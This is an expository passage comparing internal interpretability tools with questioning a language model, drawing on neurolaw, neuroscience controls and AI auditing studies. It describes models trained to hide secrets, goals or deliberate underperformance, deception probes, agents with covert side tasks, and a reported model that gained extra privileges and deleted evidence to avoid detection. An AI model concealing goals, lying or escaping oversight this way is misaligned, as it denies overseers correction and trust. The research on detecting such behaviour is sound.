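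The legal scholar Stephen Morse defends that reply in *Actions Speak Louder than Images*. For hundreds of years before brain scans existed, the law treated young people differently because they behaved differently. Morse thinks that the brain evidence shows at most a partial cause of that difference, and that having a cause does not excuse an action. All behaviour presumably has causes, so if causes were excuses, nobody would be responsible for anything.

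Morse also argues that brain evidence could not have helped if the difference in behaviour had been unclear, because researchers must identify a behaviour before looking for its basis in the brain. This goes too far, because once researchers have learned from clear cases which brain measurements go with poor self-control, they might use them in less clear ones. Morse accepts this for individual defendants.

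In individual cases, Morse considers brain evidence superfluous if it agrees with the behavioural evidence. If the two conflict, he applies a strong presumption in favour of the behavioural evidence. He compares this to a spinal scan that shows severe abnormalities in someone with no pain or stiffness, who in his view has no significant back problem. If the behaviour is unclear, he thinks valid brain evidence may decide the matter.

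One of Morse's examples is a businessman with no history of violence who strangled his wife during an argument and threw her body from a twelfth-floor window. Doctors found a large cyst pressing on his frontal cortex. Morse gives the cyst little weight because the man had shown no serious problem with reasoning before or after the killing. The businessman's case differs from that of the man whose paedophilic urges came and went with his tumour.

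In another case, a defendant said she was not intelligent enough to have formed the criminal intent the charge required, and her IQ scores were in the mid-60s. Morse suggested looking at how she had managed job applications and meetings with her children's teachers. That evidence showed her intelligence was well above average. But an IQ test is also behavioural evidence, so this case shows only that a long record of everyday behaviour can be more reliable than a short test that someone has a reason to fail.

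Morse's rule works well when a legal question is about an ability that a person has had many chances to show. The association studies support the rule. In them, brain scans accounted for at most 15% of the variance in test scores, so a scan is a poor reason to reject a good record of what someone can do.

Unresponsive patients are a harder case because, unlike the person with the abnormal spine, they can't complain of pain. Penn Today quotes Morse as saying that when brain and behaviour disagree, "you've got to believe the behavior". Anyone who applied that literally to Owen's patient would have concluded that she was unaware. Morse could answer that her behaviour was unclear, because a patient who can't move will fail to respond whether or not she understands. That is a reasonable use of his exception, but then "unclear" has to include behaviour that looks consistent, such as months without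 any response.

The tennis test also differs from a scan of a defendant's cyst because the patient has to do something when asked. Imagining a game of tennis is arguably an action, even though only a scanner can detect it. When a patient squeezes a doctor's hand on request but fails the brain test, the doctor should follow Morse's rule and rely on the squeeze rather than the test.

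## Experiments that compare internal tools with questioning the model

Unlike an unresponsive patient, a language model will answer as many questions as researchers ask. An internal tool therefore has to improve on what a good questioner would find without it.

Suppose a model secretly promotes a company's products, and researchers find an active feature labelled with the company's name. If the model would also have named the company when asked to complete the sentence "The brand I prefer is", the researchers could have found the bias without looking inside the model. Crediting the feature with the discovery would then be an example of the elicitation confounder.

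Zhong and colleagues, who proved the limit on how much accuracy an internal signal can add, also ran an experiment designed to avoid this error. They trained some models to explain their decisions honestly, some to explain them falsely, and some to give no explanation. This let them control how much an auditor could learn by questioning the models.

### Hidden rules with honest, false or missing explanations

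The researchers trained copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, and kept only copies that followed their rule more than 95% of the time. The decisions are about buying a car, choosing a film or violating a safety policy, and each is based on ten facts. Each rule is a decision tree, a branching series of questions about one to four of those facts. There were 20 models for each combination of rule size, subject and type of explanation, or 720 in all.

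In the paper's worked example, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. It reads that oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is 90 out of 100. It also reads that the user is unauthorised and has a trust score of 22 and that the request has a complexity score of 85, along with four other facts. The planted rule uses only the first three facts. The answer is yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70.

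A model trained to be honest gives those three reasons. A model trained to mislead also answers yes, but says it did so because the user is unauthorised, the complexity is above 80 and the trust score is below 50. All three statements are true of this input, so nothing in the answer shows that they are irrelevant. An auditor could test whether authorisation matters by changing the user to an authorised one. The planted rule ignores that field, so the answer would still be yes.

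The auditors in the experiment could not choose tests like this. Every auditor received the same ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's decisions. A language model, GPT-5.1, inferred a rule from them, and another, GPT-4.1, applied that rule to 90 new inputs. Some auditors also received the model's explanation, which the researchers obtained by making the model continue from "yes, because" or "no, because". Others received the output of one internal tool for the same ten inputs.

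Ten examples don't reveal much about the longer rules. A three-field rule with balanced questions sorts the inputs into eight groups, and ten random examples will miss about two of them on average. A four-field rule has 16 groups, and ten examples will miss about eight.

The table gives the percentage of new decisions that each auditor predicted correctly.

| Extra information | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
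|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similarity of activations to input words | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is related to the gradient method but more elaborate. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict from them.

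When the models' explanations were honest, asking the models worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanations were false or missing, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points compared with using the ten examples alone. The other internal tools gave no reliable gain. These included circuit tracing, the approach that revealed how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers.

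Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tool measures. The gradient methods measure each field's influence on the decision, which is close to what an auditor wants to know. The other tools mostly show which fields the model is reading about. In 80 of the car-buying models, whether a field was part of the rule explained an extra 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, after allowing for which field it was and what value it had. It explained an extra 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mainly on which field it was.

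The gradient methods were better at finding the relevant fields than the accuracy figures suggest. When the auditor had no explanation, relevance patching raised a combined measure of how many of the correct fields it named and how many of its named fields were correct from 62% to 78%. But the auditor still had to work out thresholds, such as a risk of 70. For four-field rules, it correctly predicted only 61% of decisions with relevance patching, compared with 57% with the examples alone.

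Better use of the ten examples can help almost as much as examining the model's internals. Zhong and colleagues also tested a program built with the knowledge that the rules were decision trees. It used no internal evidence, but searched for trees that fitted the examples and took a majority vote. It scored 77.1% with no explanation and 78.5% with false explanations, about the same as the gradient methods. However, a real auditor usually wouldn't know the form of the rule.

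A real auditor could also choose the questions, and could learn which of the ten fields affect a decision by changing each in turn. The gradients estimate roughly the same thing, so the advantage of the gradient methods in this experiment is partly that auditors need fewer questions. That advantage was about ten points when auditors had only three examples, and it shrank as they received more.

The main comparison gives each auditor only one extra source, so it doesn't show how much gradients would add to an honest explanation. The team also let an AI research agent try 78 combinations and refinements over about 25 hours, but the best improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

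### Models trained to keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) allowed more inventive questioning. They trained one type of model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and another to obey an encoded instruction without revealing it. A third type answered as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret from one exchange and the output of one technique.

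The most successful techniques needed no access to the model's internals. In one, called prefilling, the researchers made the model begin its reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue. In another, they had it write the user's next message, because it had been trained to keep secrets mainly in its own replies. Such techniques revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

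The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped in those two cases, but less. Almost every technique failed to extract the secret word by direct questioning. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations at that moment may contain nothing about the secret. Combining prefilling with a request for the word in another language worked better, because training had specifically suppressed the English word.

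Internal tools did better in an earlier draft of the study, in which the researchers trained two of the three types of model only on conversations related to the secret. This training biased the models' activations towards the secret even when it wasn't relevant, and made the secret word unrealistically easy to find. The researchers then added ten unrelated conversations for each related one. An internal tool's success can therefore depend on how researchers train the secret into the model.

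### Teams and agents looking for a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated judge in its training would reward, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three worked out what it was.

The result shows that wider access helps, but not how much of the benefit came from the model's internals. People often cite it as a success for interpretability because sparse autoencoders helped to uncover the aim. But the three successful teams could also search the model's training data, which included documents describing the judge's flaws, while the fourth team could only question the model. With only one team in that group, the teams' skill may also have mattered. Questioning was also of some use, since *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that prefilling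 recovered partial hints about the hidden aim.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the investigation many times with different tools. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and trained them not to confess. The agent could always chat with a model, and usually had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

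| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing ordinary text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The techniques gave no advantage until a helper model supplied a wide range of prompts to use with them. The helper also gave the agent far more answers to examine, so these results don't show that questioning beats internal tools when both receive the same effort. Sheshadri and colleagues did try to improve the internal tools, for example by filtering out incoherent sparse autoencoder features.

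The models' training affected the results as much as the choice of tool did. The five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession. The tools made little difference for models that had received the same training against confession but had learned their behaviour from example conversations. They lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points for models that had received the stronger training against confession.

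A misleading tool can waste an agent's time. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. An agent can also fail to use a correct clue. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

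In a more successful case, a model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing particular laws. The agent found this once in 16 attempts by chatting and eight times with a sparse autoencoder. When it had the helper, it succeeded 15 times with prefilling or text completion. Comparing the sparse autoencoder only with chatting would therefore overstate the benefit of looking inside, because the agent found the behaviour more often through better questioning.

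Questioning a model does not always work. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

### Detecting lies

To detect a model's lies, people can read its text or train a deception probe on its activations. In 2025, Avi Parrack and colleagues measured how much a monitor improves when it receives probe scores as well as the text. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes the improvement as weak, and negative on one dataset.

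Newer probes have done better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained statements the speaker had reason to know were false. They tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden one. After each action, they asked a question such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They supplied the answer "yes" and then "no" and compared the probe's scores, so this internal method also used questioning.

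Performance here is the chance that a monitor scores a harmful step higher than a harmless one, where 50% is guessing. On the SHADE-Arena tests, the best probe scored 98.7% and the best monitor that read only the agent's actions scored 97.7%. On BashArena, the scores were 98.0% and 97.6%. These gains are small, but running a probe takes far less computation than having a large language model read every transcript.

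The comparison was also uneven because the text monitors couldn't see the agent's written reasoning or its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). The agent's activations might have contained traces of that prompt. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one type of probe detects whether a model has instructions to deceive, not whether it carries them out. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly guarded against this by counting as harmless any steps an agent took before it began the hidden task, so a probe that only detected the instructions would have wrongly flagged those steps.

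The same study includes a stronger case for looking inside. Two models denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have it, so its denial was a lie and the other's was honest. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts looked alike, and someone who read only the denials could do no better than guess. At its usual threshold, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

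The probe detected information that was missing from the denial itself, so the elicitation confounder can't explain the probe's success on that text. An auditor with more time might still catch the model lying by asking about something else or watching how it behaves. An earlier team had found probes ineffective in the same setting, so one tool's failure shouldn't be treated as proof that internal evidence is useless.

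### Tools that turn activations into text

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction. An activation oracle is a similar tool that answers questions about activations.

Tools that describe a model's activations in words might only be repeating what the model has just read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by using activations to reconstruct the input text, then answering questions from the reconstruction. On a test of extracting facts, this method did about as well as describing the activations directly.

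However, repetition can't explain every result. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same text to three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. At the same point in the text, the tool gave a different answer for each version. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the models.

Denamganaï argues that an internal monitor can outperform someone reading the transcript only on questions that can't be answered from the transcript. The lie detection results fit this claim, since the probe's advantage was small when the agent's actions were visible and large when the two denials were alike.

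But whether a transcript is enough to answer a question depends on who reads it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small language model, could judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations evidently contained clues that it couldn't use when asked directly. Yet Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, was far more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with either the text or the descriptions.

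An auditor who can use a stronger model as the reader therefore has less need for the internal tool. Developers auditing their most capable model may not have a stronger one, so the comparison with Qwen is more relevant to them than it first appears.

Natural language autoencoders also make mistakes that are hard to spot. Denamganaï tested whether descriptions contained enough detail to separate a true account of an activation from a false one. The true account beat accounts of unrelated activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat accounts with one false claim only 60% of the time. With 35 accounts of this second kind, that is not reliably better than chance.

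Anthropic already uses these tools in real audits. Bazzani and Mossing describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to gain extra computer privileges and then removed the evidence. According to descriptions of its activations, the model removed the evidence to avoid detection. An investigator who noticed the deletion might well have suspected that already. The descriptions supported the suspicion, but nobody had an independent record of the model's motive to check them against.

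### Behaviours that nobody planted

Most of these experiments used planted behaviours because the researchers needed to know the right answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found a way to test explanations of natural behaviour. They collected unexpected responses to real users' prompts, then changed one part of each prompt to see whether the behaviour changed.

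In one example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and the model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11, because it adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", that fell to 1 in 30, so the original names had caused most of the mistakes.

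Karvonen and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether changes like this would affect a model's behaviour. Opus always saw the original transcript and a description of the change. In some trials it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the tools helped on 1,294 predictions about Gemma. Under different limits on how often Opus could use them and how much they returned, the tools changed its score by between -1.2 and +0.4 points, on the same scale as the lie detection scores. Every result was statistically compatible with no change. The team also found no gain for predictions about Qwen3-8B, or when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

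Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason why these tools had succeeded on planted behaviours but did less well on natural mistakes. A planted secret often appears in the activations as something out of place, such as the word "gold" in a conversation that never mentions it. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt. A tool might report that the model was processing "max" and describing a range, but the auditor needs to know that the first caused the second. The natural language autoencoder stated such a causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour.

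An internal tool can also look more useful than it was if the cause it found could have been guessed without it. In one published success, a model replied in Russian to an English prompt. A natural language autoencoder pointed to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. Karvonen and colleagues described this case and three others to older Claude models without revealing the causes. In each case, the models named the right cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The tool may still have helped the original investigators choose between guesses.

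The researchers also tested whether a model has special knowledge of its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own answers, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same information about Qwen. They then reversed the roles. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that either used private access to itself. This is another reason to treat a model's explanation of its behaviour as a hypothesis.

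Planted behaviours are an imperfect substitute for natural ones, and they can make either kind of method look more effective than it is. Narrow training can leave obvious traces for an internal tool to find, and it can also make questioning too easy. In *AuditBench*, text completion with the helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because it prompted them to continue similar documents. It worked much less well on models that had learned from conversations.

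The natural behaviours in Karvonen's study are also a biased sample, because the researchers kept only those they could explain by changing the prompt, which are the ones that need internal tools least. They barred tools that alter activations, since using these would come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. Their result is good evidence against relying on the internal tools they tested to explain everyday mistakes. It is weaker evidence about cases such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, where changing the prompt may not give a clear answer.

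Some behaviours fall between planted and natural. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes studying models that avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the treatment of Falun Gong detainees in China. Interpretability researchers did not plant this behaviour, but they can often check the facts the models withhold. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes also detected lies about politically sensitive topics in well-known open-weight models.

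### Whether a feature could give an early warning

An internal tool might be useful even if it finds only things that behaviour would eventually reveal, provided it finds them sooner. Research on emergent misalignment may offer an example. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad advice on one subject, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identified a sparse autoencoder feature called the "toxic persona". The feature is most active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, and increasing it was the most effective way to push a normal model towards misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four other models. Increasing a single feature made normal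 models misbehave in up to 62% of responses, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned them almost to normal.

These interventions show that the features can cause misbehaviour. To give an early warning, a feature would also have to rise during training before the model's answers became noticeably worse, and the interventions can't show whether it does.

The answer also depends on how thoroughly researchers test the model's behaviour. Suppose a model has begun to give harmful answers 1% of the time. A developer who samples 100 answers has a 37% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and might conclude that the feature rose before the behaviour changed. With 500 answers, that chance falls below 1%. A fair test would compare the feature with a behavioural test that takes similar effort, at many points during training.

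Such a study would also need models trained on harmless data for comparison, because a feature that rises during any training would give false alarms. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, call for both safeguards whenever researchers explain a change in a model's behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes, as a next step, a similar study that would track internal measures alongside the model's responses throughout training.

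### The gains side by side

Studies can match the resources given to each method by using the same questions, the same investigator or the same amount of computing. None of the studies below matched everything, and the work of building a tool is especially easy to overlook. A probe may take little effort to run only because someone has already collected thousands of labelled lies to train it.

| Study | Behavioural baseline | Internal tool | Gain from the tool | Matched budgets? |
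|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, false or missing explanations | Ten labelled decisions | Gradient methods | About 3 to 5 points | Same examples and investigator |
| Zhong and colleagues, honest explanations | Ten decisions and the model's explanation | Gradient methods instead of the explanation | 2 to 6 points worse | Same examples and investigator |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Prefilling | Logit lens, sparse autoencoders | Worse in two of three settings; nearly everything failed in the third | One exchange each; computing not matched |
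| Marks and colleagues | Questioning only (one team) | Internals and training data (three teams) | All three teams succeeded; the other failed | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | Five internal tools | From about 7 points better to 4 points worse, depending on training | Same agent and length of investigation; tool costs not matched |
| Parrack and colleagues | Monitor reading text | The same text with probe scores | Weak; negative on one dataset | Same text; the probe needed extra training |
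| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Monitor reading actions | Deception probe | 0.4 to 1 point | No; the probe needed labelled data but was cheaper to run |
| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B reading the text | Descriptions of its activations | Better than Qwen reading the text, but worse than Opus 4.8 | No |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Opus 4.8 reading the transcript | Two tools that describe activations, and sparse autoencoders | None | Same investigator; the tools were extra |

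## Controls that expose false or repackaged internal findings

Findings from inside a brain or a language model can be mistaken or redundant, and researchers need a different control to catch each problem.

### Old facts that look new

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) calls the repackaging of known facts a "circular analysis of knowledge" and illustrates it with a picture of a courting duck. The duck's head is thrown back, so from some angles it looks like a hare with wings. The Transmitter adds that someone who forgot about ducks could leave them out of the comparison and show, with sound statistical tests, that the picture matches the winged hare of Swedish myth better than it matches a rabbit, a cat or a fox.

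A statistical test compares real data with what we would expect if the new idea added nothing. Rubinov wants that expectation to come from a benchmark model, which includes all the important facts researchers have already established. Many studies instead use a strawman model, which leaves out the established facts that would explain the discovery. The new idea then almost always passes the test, so passing is weak evidence for it. Coltheart's consistency fallacy is a related mistake, in which researchers credit a theory for passing a test it could not have failed.

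Network neuroscientists study the brain as a set of regions joined by connections. One of their best-known claims is that the cortex is a "small world", with many triangles (three regions that all connect to each other) and many shortcuts between distant parts. Some have proposed that this helps the brain balance specialised and combined processing. But researchers already knew that sensory and movement regions form tight clusters and that other regions have many connections, and any network like that will have plenty of triangles and shortcuts. The cortex looks special in the usual tests because they compare it with random networks that have the same number of connections per region but no such clusters.

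Rubinov describes an invented cortical network that appears to have a "controllable core", a group of regions that need little stimulation to become active. The network scores 3.02 on a measure of this property. Random networks with the same number of connections per region but different clusters have a median score of 2.72, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). When the random networks also have the same clusters, their median rises to 3.00 and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.36).

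The clusters account for at least half of the apparent discovery and probably nearly all of it, because the original difference was 0.30 and the uncertainty interval for the remaining difference runs from −0.11 to 0.15. The interval is needed because a non-significant result alone doesn't prove that no difference remains.

To estimate how common the problem is, Rubinov evaluated network neuroscience studies from five recent years in ten journals and found at least one circular analysis in 56% of them. This suggests more than 3,000 affected studies over a decade. Rubinov calls this a rough estimate, because the sample may not represent the field and the search may have missed some papers. The estimate also doesn't show how many studies reached wrong conclusions, because Rubinov did not assess how much each study depended on the circular analysis, which was sometimes a side issue.

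The two researchers The Transmitter asked for comment responded favourably to the paper. Mac Shine of the University of Sydney welcomed it as a call for firmer theoretical foundations. Linda Douw of Amsterdam University Medical Center agreed that it can be hard to tell new findings from old ones described in new terms. But she doesn't think repetition is always a problem in itself. She thinks it becomes one when researchers believe their version should replace or revise what is already known.

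Rubinov's remedy is hard to carry out because researchers first have to agree on what they know. Rubinov concedes that in some areas, including vision, they have no benchmark model to test against. The test also can't show which of two equivalent descriptions is better. If clusters and small worlds are the same pattern, researchers can't determine from statistics alone whether the brain evolved to have clusters or small worlds. Rubinov treats the clusters as the established fact because studies of evolution, brain development and function independently support them.

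Rubinov (2025) looks for such equivalences directly in a follow-up, *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience*. The paper relates six measures of communication, control and diversity in networks to two basic ones, the size of a region's connections and how widely they are spread. Satel and Lilienfeld complained about findings that anyone could recognise as familiar, but these measures are so technical that even specialists may need a proof to see that two findings are the same.

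### A scan of a dead salmon

In 2009 a team of psychologists put a dead Atlantic salmon in an fMRI scanner and showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, reports that the team asked the fish what emotion each person must have been feeling, then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, as they would have with a human volunteer.

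The salmon study used a common threshold, p < 0.001, so a voxel with no real response had a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking active. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass by chance. In the salmon, a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the brain cavity appeared to respond to the photographs, as did a smaller area in the spinal column.

Researchers can correct for making so many comparisons. One method keeps the chance of any false positive in the whole scan below 5%. Another allows some false positives but keeps their expected share of the reported results below 5%. With either correction, the salmon had no active voxels, and it still had none when the team relaxed both limits to 25%.

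Many researchers were already correcting for multiple comparisons, so the salmon result doesn't discredit brain imaging in general, as people sometimes imply. Bennett and colleagues checked papers from 2008 and found a correction in 193 of 260 in the journal *NeuroImage* (74%) and in 60–75% of those in four other journals. At one conference session, only 9 of 42 posters used one. Researchers who didn't correct often set a stricter threshold and ignored very small clusters, but the paper cites simulations in which one such rule produced "activity" from pure noise almost every time.

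Correction also makes researchers miss some real activity, because it sets a stricter threshold. The simplest method, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, is usually too strict for brain scans because activity in neighbouring voxels tends to rise and fall together, so the tests are not really separate. Bennett and colleagues recommend methods that account for this.

### A microprocessor with known workings

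The salmon study tested whether a method finds something where there is nothing to find. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether neuroscientists' methods find the right answer when there is one. It applied them to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two numbers), and moves on to the next.

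Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate the chip running real games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They could record the state of every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a human brain.

An analysis of the wiring recovered some real structure by grouping transistors according to their connections. The groups included transistors that store information and others that control when three of the chip's registers (small internal stores) can exchange data with the rest. But neuroscientists use this method to look for types of cell, and the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the groups reflected where transistors sat in the circuit. The analysis also did not reveal the cycle of reading and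 carrying out instructions.

Jonas and Kording also disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors did not affect whether the games started, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. A researcher who didn't know how the chip works might conclude that it contains "Donkey Kong transistors". Those transistors are necessary for *Donkey Kong*, but they carry out simple steps, such as addition, that many programs use, and the pattern probably would not hold for other games.

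The study doesn't show that these methods fail equally badly on brains. Jonas and Kording say that a large mammal's brain has far more specialised parts than the chip does, so damage to one part may be more informative. They add that the experiment might have worked better if the chip had been repeating one arithmetic operation instead of running a whole game, which fits the advice of Krakauer and his colleagues to analyse behaviour carefully first. Jonas and Kording don't dismiss wiring maps either, since they needed one to simulate the chip. But brains are noisier and much larger than the chip, so neuroscientists have reason to worry when a method can't explain the easier system even with perfect data.

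### Random networks as a control

AI researchers can run a control like the dead salmon scan by testing a method on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any learned skills the method seems to find in it are false findings.

The best-known early example concerned saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image or text that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some of these maps still looked plausible after the network's weights were randomised. Such a map may outline the dog in a photograph only because the dog has clear edges, in which case it reveals nothing about how the network recognises dogs.

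*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this check into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the real network and to many random copies of it, then calculate:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 copies it is about 0.01.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell whether a film review was positive or negative from the activations of the language model BERT. At every layer, the probes did far better than guessing but not reliably better than probes trained on 100 random copies of BERT, although the later layers trended that way. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, beat the random copies only in the middle layers.

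These probes were detecting real information. A review that contains the word "awful" gives even a random network a distinctive input, and much of that information survives the random layers. It would be a mistake to say that BERT had computed the reviewer's opinion when the probe could have learned it from the words. A random network can therefore also expose a finding that repackages information already present in the input.

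Some findings pass the test. The same researchers used the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The numbers that represent each word before the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation. When the researchers kept those numbers but randomised the layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers raised it slightly above 45%, and by the last layer they beat the randomised versions by far too much to be chance. Pythia's layers had therefore learned something about geography, though much less than the raw score suggests.

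Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of each. A larger language model then described each sampled feature and used the description to judge whether the words highlighted in new passages were words that activated the feature. An accurate description should help the model judge correctly.

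In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that replaced each word with new random numbers every time it appeared, which left no consistent words for a feature to respond to. A high score may therefore simply mean that a feature reliably responds to a particular word.

Heap and colleagues object to using the average score as proof that a tool has found what a model learned, but they don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while most features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few words. Earlier researchers had also found clear differences between trained and random networks in one-layer language models and chess-playing models. Heap and colleagues found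 a larger gap in their smallest models too.

In a later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed one half of each autoencoder at random values, or let it move only slightly from them, and trained the rest as usual. On activations from trained language models, the partly random versions scored nearly as well as normal ones.

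| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the model's activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Descriptions that match what a feature responds to | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting chosen concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is surprising because that test intervenes on the model, which researchers usually regard as stronger evidence than a description. Given these results, a good score on these tests is weak evidence that a feature corresponds to something the model uses. The results don't prove that ordinary features are meaningless, because the partly random tools had still had some training.

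Korznikov and colleagues also ran an experiment in which, as with the microprocessor, the right answer was known. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version where every feature was equally common. Heap and colleagues mainly used TopK, so their results are probably not due to an unusually poor autoencoder.

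### When several circuits fit the same network

A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour may be only one of several that do. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks trained on simple logic problems. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network.

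*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a simple network that receives a 0 or a 1 and copies it to two parts, A and B. It outputs 1 if either part contains a 1, so the output always equals the input. To find the circuit responsible, researchers often switch off everything outside a candidate and check that the output stays the same. In this network, A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass this test. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle which one is responsible, because A and B are the same size.

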